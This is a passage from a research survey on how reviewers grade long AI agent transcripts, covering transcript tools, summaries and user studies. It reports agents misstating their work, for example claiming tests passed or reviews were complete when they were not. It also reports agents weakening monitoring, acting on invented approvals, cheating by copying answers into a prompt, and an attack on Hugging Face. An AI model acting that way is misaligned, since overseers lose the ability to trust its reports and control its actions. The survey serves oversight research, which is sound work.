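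The results depend heavily on the rubric, the description of the behaviour. Transluce warns that models interpret rubrics literally and inconsistently, and that people often find a behaviour such as cheating easier to recognise than to define. Docent's refinement assistant proposes a rubric, asks the user about unclear cases, and rewrites the rubric when the user disagrees with a label.

Transluce no longer recommends these features as the main way to use Docent, and keeps *Search and clustering* and similar pages for existing users. In June 2026, Transluce's *A framework for verifiable analysis of AI behavior* introduced their replacement, in which a coding agent writes a short program that the user can inspect. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, some steps select and count records without a language model, while others ask a model a question about each record. In the main example,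 a query picks 100 transcripts, a model writes a sentence or two about the mistakes in each, and another model sorts these summaries into five to ten groups.

The reviewer can see what the program did, but may have to trace a result back through several steps to find its source. Transluce notes that each step can cite only its direct inputs. In the example, the groups can therefore cite only the short summaries, which the reviewer has to follow to the transcripts. If the first model left a mistake out of its summary, that mistake can't appear in any group.

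Transluce also advises users to ask a model for data rather than for confirmation of a hypothesis, because a model told to compare two runs will probably describe a difference even if there isn't a real one. A reviewer of the TabPFN run would do better to ask for every experiment on artificially shifted data, with turn numbers, than to ask whether the agent gave up too early.

This approach works best for measuring how common a behaviour is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, for example, reports that agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of coding sessions. A reviewer with one long run could treat each sub-agent's transcript as a separate record and group those that reported failed experiments, but the groups would not show how one decision led to the next.

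### Inspect Scout and the seven steps

Transect builds on Inspect Scout, a library for writing scanners and running them on thousands of transcripts. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes ready-made scanners for refusals, calls to unavailable tools, and signs that a model knows it is taking a test. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, set out a procedure for using the library:

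1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Put the logs in a database and deal with incomplete runs.
3. Read some transcripts and explore the rest with simple searches.
4. Turn the general question into one about specific signals in the text.
5. Write a scanner for those signals.
6. Compare the scanner's labels with human labels.
7. Use the results to flag problems or for statistical analysis.

In their worked example, agents did unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity tasks, and reading some transcripts showed that they sometimes refused to continue. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others because models, especially those of different generations, refused in different words. A search phrase that works for one model, as refusal phrases did for B4 in the UK AI Security Institute's study, may fail for another.

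Dubois and colleagues then used a language model as a scanner to sort whole transcripts into four classes, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal. On 400 samples, its labels matched the human ones 99.0% of the time. It is unclear which model achieved this, because the paper names GPT-5 in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next. The team also changed a definition after reviewing the results and then compared the scanner with the same human labels again, so the second comparison was not an independent test. The more important limit for graders is that a refusal is fairly easy to recognise, so they should not expect 99% agreement from a scanner that looks for ideas an agent dropped too early.

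Dubois and colleagues recommend splitting long transcripts into pieces, because models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text. They also advise having the model cite the relevant passage, since scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. It is still unclear how quickly scanners become less reliable as transcripts get longer.

People also need to check a sample of what the scanner did not flag, because checking only the flagged cases removes false alarms but doesn't reveal missed ones. When NIST, the US standards agency, looked for cheating by agents, people confirmed each case the agency reported, but NIST still warns that its tool may have missed some.

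### Labelling steps and listing decisions

Some tools work on single steps or choices, which is closer to what a grader needs. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a workbench for people who want to label the steps of a run themselves. The workbench nests the steps, so a sub-agent's searches appear beneath the instruction that started them. Users write their own questions and can make one depend on the answer to another, such as asking what went wrong only if a step has been marked as critical. A model can suggest questions and draft answers, and users can edit both.

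In one of their examples, a run gave the right answer despite several bad steps. One sub-agent wasted eight search cycles on Charlie Chaplin and Marlon Brando. Another was asked whether the man they had found was an actor. It reasoned that he was a software engineer but answered yes.

Huang and colleagues report that two models agreed on 91% of answers. There were only 22 answers, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 72% to 97%. The comparison included no human labels.

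*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 researchers who use agents, all of whom found it hard to reconstruct what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an experiment had used a sample of 20 instead of 2,000. Atlas displays a run as a tree that starts from the research goal and branches into the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. Rejected directions stay visible with the recorded reasons, so a grader can see the alternatives next to the choice. But the tree would probably not show the sample of 20 as a branch, because the agent never presented it as a choice.

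Automated Information Triage prepares a list of key decision points for expert reviewers. According to ICML's *From Scores to Process Evidence*, the abstract of a 2026 conference keynote, experts first decide what the test should show, what counts as success and which milestones matter. Scanners and model judges then produce the decision points, an account of the run, and links to the evidence. The abstract gives no results and does not resolve whether the signals are valid or when assistance becomes automated judgement.

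An experiment suggests that models are not yet good at listing the important decisions in a coding agent's work. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, used real sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did. They gave eight models only the part of each session before the objection and asked which decisions the user should check. The models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 at identifying the decision behind the objection. Arranging the record into a graph of related activities helped seven of the eight, but the best score was only 0.52.

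The test counts only one decision per session, so a model may have named others that also deserved a check. Research runs may be easier or harder than the sessions tested. Still, a reviewer who reads only around the decisions on a model's list should expect to miss some important ones.

### What each aid finds and misses

| Aid | Finds | Misses | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | The order of the work, long phases, activities that seem to be absent | How long things took, and behaviour that isn't the main activity of a turn | Turns under one label contain other work when the reviewer opens them |
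| Event markers | Compactions, operator messages, sub-agent launches | Events missing from the log, and choices the agent never announced | A later turn refers to an event that has no marker |
| Keyword search | File names, error messages, fixed phrases | Different wording, and things the agent failed to do | Reading a few turns uncovers cases that the search missed |
| Model search | Behaviour that agents describe in varied words | Cases that don't fit the model's interpretation of the question, and details in long passages | The cited passage doesn't support the label, or a sample of unflagged turns contains cases |
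| Clustering | Common types of mistake across runs or sub-agents | Rare faults, the order of events, and anything the summaries left out | Cases in one group turn out to have different causes |
| Decision-point list | Changes of plan and other announced choices | Default settings, silent choices and inaction | A random turn or an early promise leads to a decision that isn't on the list |

For grading, a tool's most important errors are omissions, and reviewers can find most of them only by reading turns the tool did not select. Combining tools helps when they rely on different information. A keyword search and a structural scanner can expose a mistake in a model's labels, but a token count grouped by those labels will repeat it.

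### Setting up a tool for grading decisions

A subject expert and someone who knows what the log records should write the label vocabulary together. They should develop it on other runs and finalize it before anyone analyses the run under review. The labels should describe what the agent did and leave the reviewer to judge whether the decision was good. For example, "dropped an approach" is a suitable label, but "gave up too early" is not, because the labelling model would then be judging the decision.

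Because one label per turn can hide a decision, it is better to ask separate yes-or-no questions about each turn. For an open-ended research project, these might be:

- Does the agent propose a new explanation or approach?
- Does it drop an approach or stop an experiment?
- Does it change the plan, the data or the measure of success?
- Does it treat a question as settled?
- Does it promise to do something later?

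Nobody has established whether a model answers better when given all five questions at once or one at a time, so the team should try both on a few dozen turns. The team should also give the model the full text of each turn instead of Transect's default excerpts.

The most useful events to mark are those that changed what the agent knew or could do: compactions, crashes and restarts, operator messages, failed experiments, and the return of a sub-agent's results. Markers every six hours and at every tenth of the budget would make up for the missing time scale. Edits to the plan and deletions from the manuscript are also worth marking, since an agent may change course in them without saying so. Transect extracts some of these events, but others need a custom scanner.

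The reviewer should check by hand every label that supports a verdict. If the verdict is that the agent did too little of something, the reviewer also needs to read turns without that label, starting with the categories where it was most likely mislabeled. To look for missing hypotheses in the TabPFN run, the reviewer would start with turns labeled "Reflecting", "Evidence interpretation" and "Research engineering".

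The reviewer should next check the turns where the passes disagreed. The TabPFN run has 106 of these for research activities, and reading them all would take about 14 hours, so the reviewer may have to read only a sample. The sample should include some turns where the passes agreed, because otherwise nobody will question those labels. The reviewer should read the selected turns in random order, without seeing the model's labels.

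If the check finds many errors, the team can rewrite the definitions, but it should test the new ones on turns other than those that prompted the change. If the labels are still poor, the reviewer can ignore them and navigate by the event markers and turn numbers, which don't depend on a model's judgement.

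## What summaries of agent work leave out or change

Reviewers who can't read a whole transcript often begin with a summary. It may be a self-report, which is the agent's closing account of what it did, or a third-party summary, which another model or a person wrote after going through the transcript. Either can mislead by omitting something the reviewer needs or by distorting what happened. Omissions are harder to catch than distortions because they leave the reviewer no claim to check against the transcript.

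Most of the evidence comes from agent transcripts, nearly all of them from coding, file review or question answering. The research on scientific summaries used published papers.

### How much of the work a self-report covers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' self-reports with records of what the agents did. They used 5,851 sessions, containing 355,942 tool calls, in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. A session can leave three records: the plan the agent stated as it worked, the log of its tool calls, and its final message to the developer. The agent writes the plan and the message, but the software around it writes the log, so the log can be used to check both.

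Their first measure, omission, is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim ÷ all actions in the log)

Omission averaged 90.6% over the 5,115 sessions that had both a report and a log. Agents therefore mentioned about one action in eleven.

The second measure, recoverability, is how well a reader could rebuild the log from the report alone. A language model listed the types of action each report implied, such as reading a file or running a command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich scored each list against the log with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were right with the share of real actions that were listed. The average score was 0.20 out of 1.

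Both results depend heavily on length. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Because each claim could match only one action, a report with four claims about 59 actions omits at least 93% of them by this measure, even if every claim is accurate and well chosen. An agent that reported updating twelve test files would get credit for one edit. Length also limits recoverability, since a list of four correct actions scores only 0.13 against a log of 59. The figures show that self-reports are brief, but they don't measure whether agents left out the right things.

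A summary can leave out many actions and still be good, since a report of every action would be as long as the log and few readers need to know about fifty file reads. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a high rate is a weak warning sign. An omission matters if the missing information would change the reader's answer to the question they are asking. For someone grading the agent's decisions, that could be one dropped method among a hundred routine actions.

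Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, looked for omissions that matter. They gave 12 models file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked the agents to explain how they had scoped the review. All the files would have fitted in the models' context, and a file counted as covered if the agent saw even one distinctive line of it. Agents still missed at least one required file in 774 of 1,140 runs. They disclosed the gap in 152 of those runs, did not mention it in 213, and claimed to have reviewed everything in 409.

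Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% came with a misleading report. Leaving out the gap was misleading because the user had asked what the review covered. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

### Reports that drift back towards the plan

A self-report may resemble what the agent meant to do more than what it did. To test for this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turned each plan, log and report into a sequence of six action types: reading, writing, executing, using the network, managing tasks or sub-agents, and other. They compared the sequences by the length of their longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the largest number of steps that appear in both in the same order, with gaps allowed.

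Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ steps in the plan

Repair measures whether the report fits the plan better than it fits the log:

repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] ÷ claims in the report

In an invented example, an agent plans to read a configuration file, edit the program and run the tests. It reads three files, makes two edits and stops without running the tests. It then reports that it read the configuration, updated the program and passed the tests. The log contains two of the three planned steps in order, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. All three claims match the plan but only two match the log, so repair is (3 − 2)/3 = 0.33. Three of the five actions have no matching claim, so omission is 60%.

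In the 2,646 sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could recover a plan, agents abandoned 27.7% of planned steps on average, and mean divergence was 0.36. Reports did not generally favour the plan over the log. Median repair was zero, and repair was positive in only 38.7% of sessions. But repair rose with divergence, with a Spearman correlation of 0.55 (1 would mean that both measures ranked the sessions identically). Reports fitted the log better when agents kept to the plan, but tended to fit the abandoned plan better when agents departed from it most.

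Part of this correlation comes from the formulas. If divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so it contains every step that the report shares with the plan. Repair then can't rise above zero, whatever the agent wrote. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three sequences and the result barely changed, but controlling for length doesn't remove this link. Shuffling the reports between sessions and recalculating would show how much of the correlation the formulas produce on their own.

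The six action types are also too coarse for judging research. An agent that plans to run experiments on three methods but runs every experiment on one method could have a divergence of zero, because it executes code either way. The sessions were all coding work, 83% of them in Claude Code. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich considered two collections of other kinds of agent work, but one contained no text by the agents, and they didn't process the other in time.

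The finding still gives reviewers a reason to compare the self-report with the log most carefully where the agent changed course.

### Claims that the record doesn't support

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were unsupported, but their method failed its own validation. They used simple rules to check claims that named a file or a command, and a language model to check most of the others. When they coded 99 of the model-checked claims by hand, without seeing the model's verdicts, their codes matched those verdicts only 56% of the time (kappa 0.185). The model marked 67% of the claims as supported, compared with 36% in the hand coding. It wrongly marked 37 claims as supported and seven as unsupported.

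Because the model was so lenient, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat its figure of 35.3% unsupported claims as a minimum and base no conclusions on it. The model also helped match claims to actions, so the true omission rate may be somewhat higher than 90.6%.

The hand-coded cases are more informative. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code), but its log showed only that it had inspected an automated build and read some files.

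Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, hand-labelled reports from the same collection of sessions. One researcher compared each report with the record and another verified the labels. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or could not support.

Yang and colleagues also classified 339 faulty claims from cases where a user challenged the agent and it admitted the problem. Overstated success accounted for 69%. One agent, for example, added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code was discarding every command. The sample probably favours errors that users can easily notice, such as a false claim of success followed by a crash, over errors that may never cause visible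 trouble, such as a misdescribed experiment.

Yang and colleagues' automatic checker, FaithDetector, did much better than the earlier one. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the record, guided by the types of error found in the first part of the study. On 419 reports it reached a macro-F1 of 93%, an average of its scores on faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

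A stronger model and access to the preceding record probably explain some of the improvement. The tests also differed, since Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked only claims that their simple rules couldn't settle. A team that wants to use a checker for grading should test it on claims from its own transcripts. A checker can verify "the tests passed" from the log, but to verify "the alternatives were not promising" it has to judge how well the agent tested them.

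### Notes an agent writes for itself

Agents also summarise their work during a run, in the notes they continue from after a context compaction. These notes can leave out information or include claims that were never true.

In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) looked for invented permissions and requirements in model-written summaries. Two small open-weight models worked on artificial office and coding tasks, and each task had a definitive list of what the agent was allowed to do. In one set of about 2,100 summaries, unsupported restrictions appeared in 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's, and unsupported approvals appeared in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. These are minimum rates because two AI readers checked only the summaries that a rule-based program had flagged.

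An invented approval can affect what the agent does next. In one task, a colleague approved renaming an item and withdrew the approval two steps later, but the agent's notes still included the approval. Chu restarted the agent from those notes four times, and it renamed the item twice. When Chu replaced the sentence recording the approval with neutral filler, the agent never renamed the item. Across 30 such cases, the replacement reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. But Chu chose this combined analysis after seeing the data, and the drop was smaller in a later set, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. The planned test found no reliable effect for invented restrictions.

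A grader should read the notes from a compaction before judging the decisions that follow it. If the agent breaks a rule that the notes omit, the fault may lie in how it wrote them, but if the notes include the rule, the fault lies in the later decision. A third-party summary that skips compactions would hide this difference.

### Errors in model-written summaries

A third-party summary avoids the problem of an agent reporting on itself, but it can still contain mistakes. One that matters for research decisions is drawing broader conclusions than the source does. A model might turn a result about the patients in one trial into a statement about patients in general, or turn a finding into a recommendation. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined this problem by comparing 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original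 abstracts and articles.

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Claude models had the lowest rates. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. Asking for accuracy was associated with more broad conclusions than simply asking for a summary.

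If a transcript summary left out the test conditions, "the detector failed on artificially shifted data" would become "the detector doesn't work". A grader who read only the second version would think the agent had a good reason to drop the detector.

Peters and Chin-Yee collected their last summaries in March 2025, and newer models may do better. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found no invented or distorted content in 75 answers from GPT-5 and 75 from Gemini 2.5 Pro about cancer research papers. With no such errors in 75 answers, each model's true error rate could still be as high as about 4%. The models also tended to leave out the same things, so asking a second model may not reveal what the first one omitted. They were answering set questions about single papers, which is easier than deciding what matters in a week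 of agent work.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that people's advantage over models in summarizing scientific papers grew with the length of the paper. The study divided the papers into three groups by length. Between the shortest group and the longest, people's advantage in faithfulness rose from 0.26 to 0.57 points on the study's rating scale, and their advantage in informativeness rose from 0.18 to 0.54. Even a long paper is far shorter than the transcripts discussed here.

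Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, tested summaries of agent transcripts directly. They compared a single request to a language model with a method that builds the summary in stages:

1. A language model divides the user's request into separate requirements.
2. At each step of the run, it notes whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled, and what evidence the transcript contains.
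3. A program removes any entry that doesn't point to a suitable place in the transcript.
4. The program compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence and marks mismatches, such as a requirement that the agent treated as settled without support.
5. A language model writes the summary from this structured report alone.

People judged all 32 staged summaries faithful to the transcript, compared with 48% of the 23 direct summaries that both people and a model rated. The direct method produced no summary for six of the 32 transcripts. The structured reports scored 0.816 out of 1 for how well they matched reports that people had built from the same transcripts, compared with 0.061 when the model filled in the same structure in a single attempt.

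That second comparison used a strict score that counted an entry as an error if even one reference was wrong. People still judged 87% of the summaries written from the low-scoring structured reports to be faithful, so a poor report didn't usually lead to a false summary. The study used one small model, gemini-3.1-flash-lite, on question-answering tasks, and 21 of the 32 transcripts had ten steps or fewer, so the difference may not be the same size for long research runs. Requiring a reference for each statement still makes errors easier to find.

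Vineis and colleagues also had a model grade the summaries. It rated the overall quality of 83% of the direct summaries as satisfactory, while people who had studied the transcripts were satisfied with 22%.

### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case in which experts had to delegate nearly all of their reading. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if each transcript were only one million tokens long, one person would need nearly 70,000 hours to read them all.

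The investigators gave the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed sub-agents. These agents looked for patterns, selected passages for people to inspect, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. At 500 words a page, a thousand pages would take 35 hours to read, so the analysis itself needed selective reading. METR often found it hard to understand, and the most important findings often didn't stand out.

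Spot-checking was difficult too, because an excerpt made little sense without much of the surrounding transcript, so the investigators often had to defer to the analysis agents. The investigators know of several errors these agents made. One agent left out a large amount of data when it made a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

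GPT-5.6 Sol also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its account didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent, running the same model, to look again, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the action.

This bias would be especially harmful in grading. An agent usually gives a reason when it drops an approach, and a summariser that adopts the agent's viewpoint will present that reason as the explanation. The reviewer then reads the agent's justification instead of a description of the evidence.

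METR describes its investigators' experience and didn't run an experiment, so it gives no error rate for the summaries. The investigators found that better prompts helped somewhat. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done the investigation in six days without AI. A reviewer with one transcript has an easier job, because 30 important passages are few enough to read in context.

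### One decision in three summaries

A summary can mislead a grader without containing a false statement. One example is the exploration phase of the Personas run, one of the shadow evaluations described earlier. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agent planned to evaluate three methods over 36 to 48 hours, and their chart shows a 42-hour budget. The agent quickly tested the first method, saw some basic positive results and disregarded the others, having settled on a method after five hours.

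The study team had tried to prevent this. Agents in the pilot runs had committed too early, so the team barred agents from writing the paper during the first 48 hours unless a sub-agent judged that they had explored enough.

The following three summaries are constructed examples based on the facts in the study. The first is neutral:

> The agent planned to evaluate three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It briefly tested the first and got some basic positive results. After about five hours it settled on a method and did not pursue the others. It was not allowed to start writing before hour 48 unless a sub-agent judged the exploration sufficient.

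The second is led by the plan:

> The agent began with an exploration phase, for which it had budgeted 42 hours and identified three methods. Early tests gave positive results, and the agent chose a method to develop for its paper.

The third is led by the outcome:

An expert gave the agent's paper 2 out of 6. An early test of its planned main finding had produced nothing, and a later experiment overturned the paper's headline claim. The agent had committed to a method early and used just over a third of its token budget.

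The table gives what a grader could learn from each one.

| Question about the decision | Neutral | Plan-led | Outcome-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many methods did the agent have in mind? | Three | Three | No answer |
| Did it try the others before choosing? | No | No answer, though readers may assume it did | No answer |
| How long did it explore? | About 5 hours of a planned 36 to 48 | Only the planned 42 hours | "Early", with no figure |
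| What evidence did it have when it chose? | Basic positive results from a brief test | Positive results of unknown strength | No answer |
| Why did it leave the other methods? | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Did the choice cause the poor result? | No answer | No answer | No answer, though readers may assume it did |

A grader who reads the plan-led summary would probably approve of the decision, since the agent seems to have explored widely and followed the evidence. The outcome-led summary encourages disapproval, but based on events after the decision. Only the neutral summary includes the most important comparison, between the planned exploration and the five hours the agent spent.

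Even with the neutral summary, the reviewer would have to open the transcript to settle the grade. They would need to know how large the first test was, whether the agent gave a reason for leaving the other methods, whether a sub-agent had approved the end of exploration, and whether the plan was still in the agent's context.

The study's own account shows how a general statement can hide such details. Kirgis and colleagues write that both agents quickly rejected their hypotheses on the basis of small datasets and weak tests. In the Personas example, however, the agent seems to have set two methods aside untested because the first one looked good. A grader might judge that mistake differently from rejecting a method after a weak test.

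Templates for model-written summaries can also omit information. The one in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) has four fields: the goal, the context the agent explored, its edits and an overview of its path. It has no field for options the agent rejected. The model must describe visible actions without guessing whether they were correct or what unseen reasoning led to them, which is a good rule for a neutral summary.

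*GenMem* (2026) uses a template that focuses more on outcomes. It covers which steps most affected the final answer, and why the run could be reused or where it probably went wrong. This suits its purpose of helping later agents learn from earlier runs. In grading, it would leave out a careless choice that happened to do no harm, because it selects decisions by their results.

### What a summary for graders must keep

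A summary for graders should have an entry for each decision point, with the following information:

- The options the agent considered, along with any in its instructions or plan that it didn't consider.
- The evidence it had at that moment, including the size of each test. Later results belong in a separate part, which the reviewer opens only after giving a provisional grade.
- When the agent decided, how much time and budget it had left, and how long it had planned to spend.
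- The paths it dropped, the last test of each, and whether it ever returned to them. If the agent gave no reason, the entry should record that, and the summariser shouldn't supply one.
- A link to the turn behind each statement. For a statement that something never happened, the entry needs the range of turns searched and the search method.

The invented run from the reading schedule, in which an agent dropped its second method at turn 195, could have this entry:

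> At turn 195, the agent drops the second method, giving the reason that it is "unlikely to work". The plan lists three methods (turn 14). The evidence is one failed run (turn 191), and the log contains a memory warning (turn 188) that the agent doesn't mention. The agent also doesn't discuss repeating the run or changing the settings. It had planned ten hours for this method and used two, and it had 31 hours and over half the budget left. For the separate part on later events, searches for the method's name and script found no return to it in turns 196–640.

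The entry presents the agent's reason as something the agent wrote and puts the evidence next to it, so the reviewer can see that one failed run and an unexplained warning are weak support for it. The entry doesn't add that the agent gave up too soon, because the reviewer would then be judging the summariser's opinion as well as the agent's decision.

Entries of this kind are short enough to read in full. Thirty of them at 150 words each come to 4,500 words, or about 19 minutes of reading. Checking them takes much longer, because the reviewer has to read each linked turn, and often the turns around it, to see whether it supports the statement.

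By the earlier estimate for the TabPFN orchestrator's transcript, checking all 30 entries would take 27 hours, and checking six chosen at random would take about five and a half. Even if those six are accurate, as many as ten of the 30 could contain an error (at 95% confidence). A small random check can expose a bad summary, but it can't confirm that every entry in a good one is accurate. The reviewer should therefore also open the turns behind every entry that could change the overall grade.

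## How displays, summaries and draft labels affect reviewers' verdicts

A reviewer can have an accurate summary and a good timeline and still reach the wrong verdict, so researchers can only tell whether such aids improve verdicts by comparing people's judgements with and without them. A few groups have done this with agent transcripts, but their runs were mostly far shorter than the six-day research runs described earlier, and most participants checked answers or looked up facts rather than grading decisions. The evidence on draft labels comes partly from projects that annotated agent transcripts and partly from experiments with short texts.

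### Checking an agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its interface lists the agent's actions in words, next to screenshots of the pages it visited.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. The final result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes and ten of twelve attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them arrived at the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent's text listed three items in the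 basket and the participant believed it, although the browser showed two.

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays of finished runs by hand:

- a flowchart of the agent's main actions
- a short explanation of the answer, with citations that opened the relevant screenshots
- a list of the requirements the answer had to meet, with ticks, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum member would bring no guests

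Participants judged three answers with each display, and two of the three were wrong. They could open the full record at any time. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
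| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8.7 minutes |

The list looks much better than the flowchart, but the difference is only six judgements. Each display also came with different tasks, and the flowchart's may have been harder. Participants spent the most time with the list and went back to the full record eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations, so some of the list's benefit may come from reading more of the record.

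The third study was a fairer test. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list into the full record, so that clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the passage it was based on. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record, and the researchers balanced the order and tasks. Half the answers were wrong. The table gives Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

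| Measure | Ordinary record | With linked list | g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per verdict, when participants caught the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, when they missed the error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, when they rightly accepted an answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

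Participants found errors about 40 seconds faster with the list, although the interval for that difference includes zero. Accuracy barely rose, from 35 correct verdicts out of 48 with the ordinary record to 37 with the list. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The gain came entirely from right answers, two of which participants rejected when they used the ordinary record.

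The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary record, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident than people who accepted a right one, but with the list they were about equally confident. Low confidence would then be a much weaker sign of error for a review team that uses it to choose verdicts for a second look. However, each average for missed errors comes from only 11 verdicts, and one person may have given several of them, so the effect could be much smaller.

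Two features of the study limit how well its results apply to grading. Participants could use the web freely and many did the task themselves, which graders can't do for a six-day research run. This freedom may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces. The researchers also based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. They suspect that the ticks raised confidence. A model that builds such a list from an agent's statements could easily produce the same false ticks.

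### How a reasonable process hides a mistake

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Half of the participants gave this kind of reason at least once.

This mistake is easy to make because an agent can choose a sensible plan and carry it out badly. In the first study, the agent usually went to the right recipe site and looked for tuna appetizers, as a person would, but then failed to scroll down to some of the recipes. A flowchart of such a run would show a visit to the site, a search and a saved file. A reviewer who sees that these steps match what they would have done may conclude that the answer is right without checking whether the agent saw the whole page.

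Visible evidence misled some participants in a similar way. They accepted an answer because the display included a screenshot for every criterion, but they hadn't opened all the screenshots or had overlooked what was in them.

An overview of the process can still reveal a missing step. One participant noticed that an agent had relied on reviews without ever reading them to see whether the reviewer had a child. But an overview doesn't show how well the agent carried out each step.

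People who grade decisions are at least as prone to this problem, because they are grading the process. "The agent tested six approaches, found no usable signal and wrote up a negative result" describes a reasonable piece of research, but it omits the weakness in the TabPFN run, which was that the tests used artificially shifted data. A grader therefore has to judge both whether a step made sense and whether the agent did it well enough to rely on the result. A list of assumptions helps with this more than a flowchart, because it can include the assumption that artificial shifts resemble real ones. However, the third study gives no reason to expect graders to question an assumption just because it is listed. One participant accepted a result partly because the assumptions "make sense to me as well".

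### Finding facts and judging decisions

Studies of other interfaces have found clearer benefits, mostly for looking things up. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) compared their graphical interface with the standard dashboard of Hermes, an open-source agent. Eight people each reviewed two runs, one in each interface, and answered 14 or 15 questions about each run. In one kind of run the agent trained an image classifier, and in the other it improved a prompt for medical questions. The questions covered, for example, how the agent had spent its time, which files it had produced and what it had typed into the terminal.

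Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard (p = 0.023). AgentGUI saved the most time on questions about output files and time use. Participants answered 93% of the questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard (p = 0.031), although one score of 50% lowered the dashboard's average. They also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI. Both interfaces contained the same kinds of information, so the difference probably comes from how AgentGUI arranged it.

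The runs lasted only 19 to 40 minutes, and the quiz included hints about where to look. More importantly for grading, participants didn't have to judge the agent's choices, even questionable ones. In one run, the agent wrote the answers to its practice questions into its final prompt, which the instructions forbade. It scored 100% on those questions and 42% on new ones. A participant could get full marks for finding the file containing that prompt without recognising that the agent had cheated.

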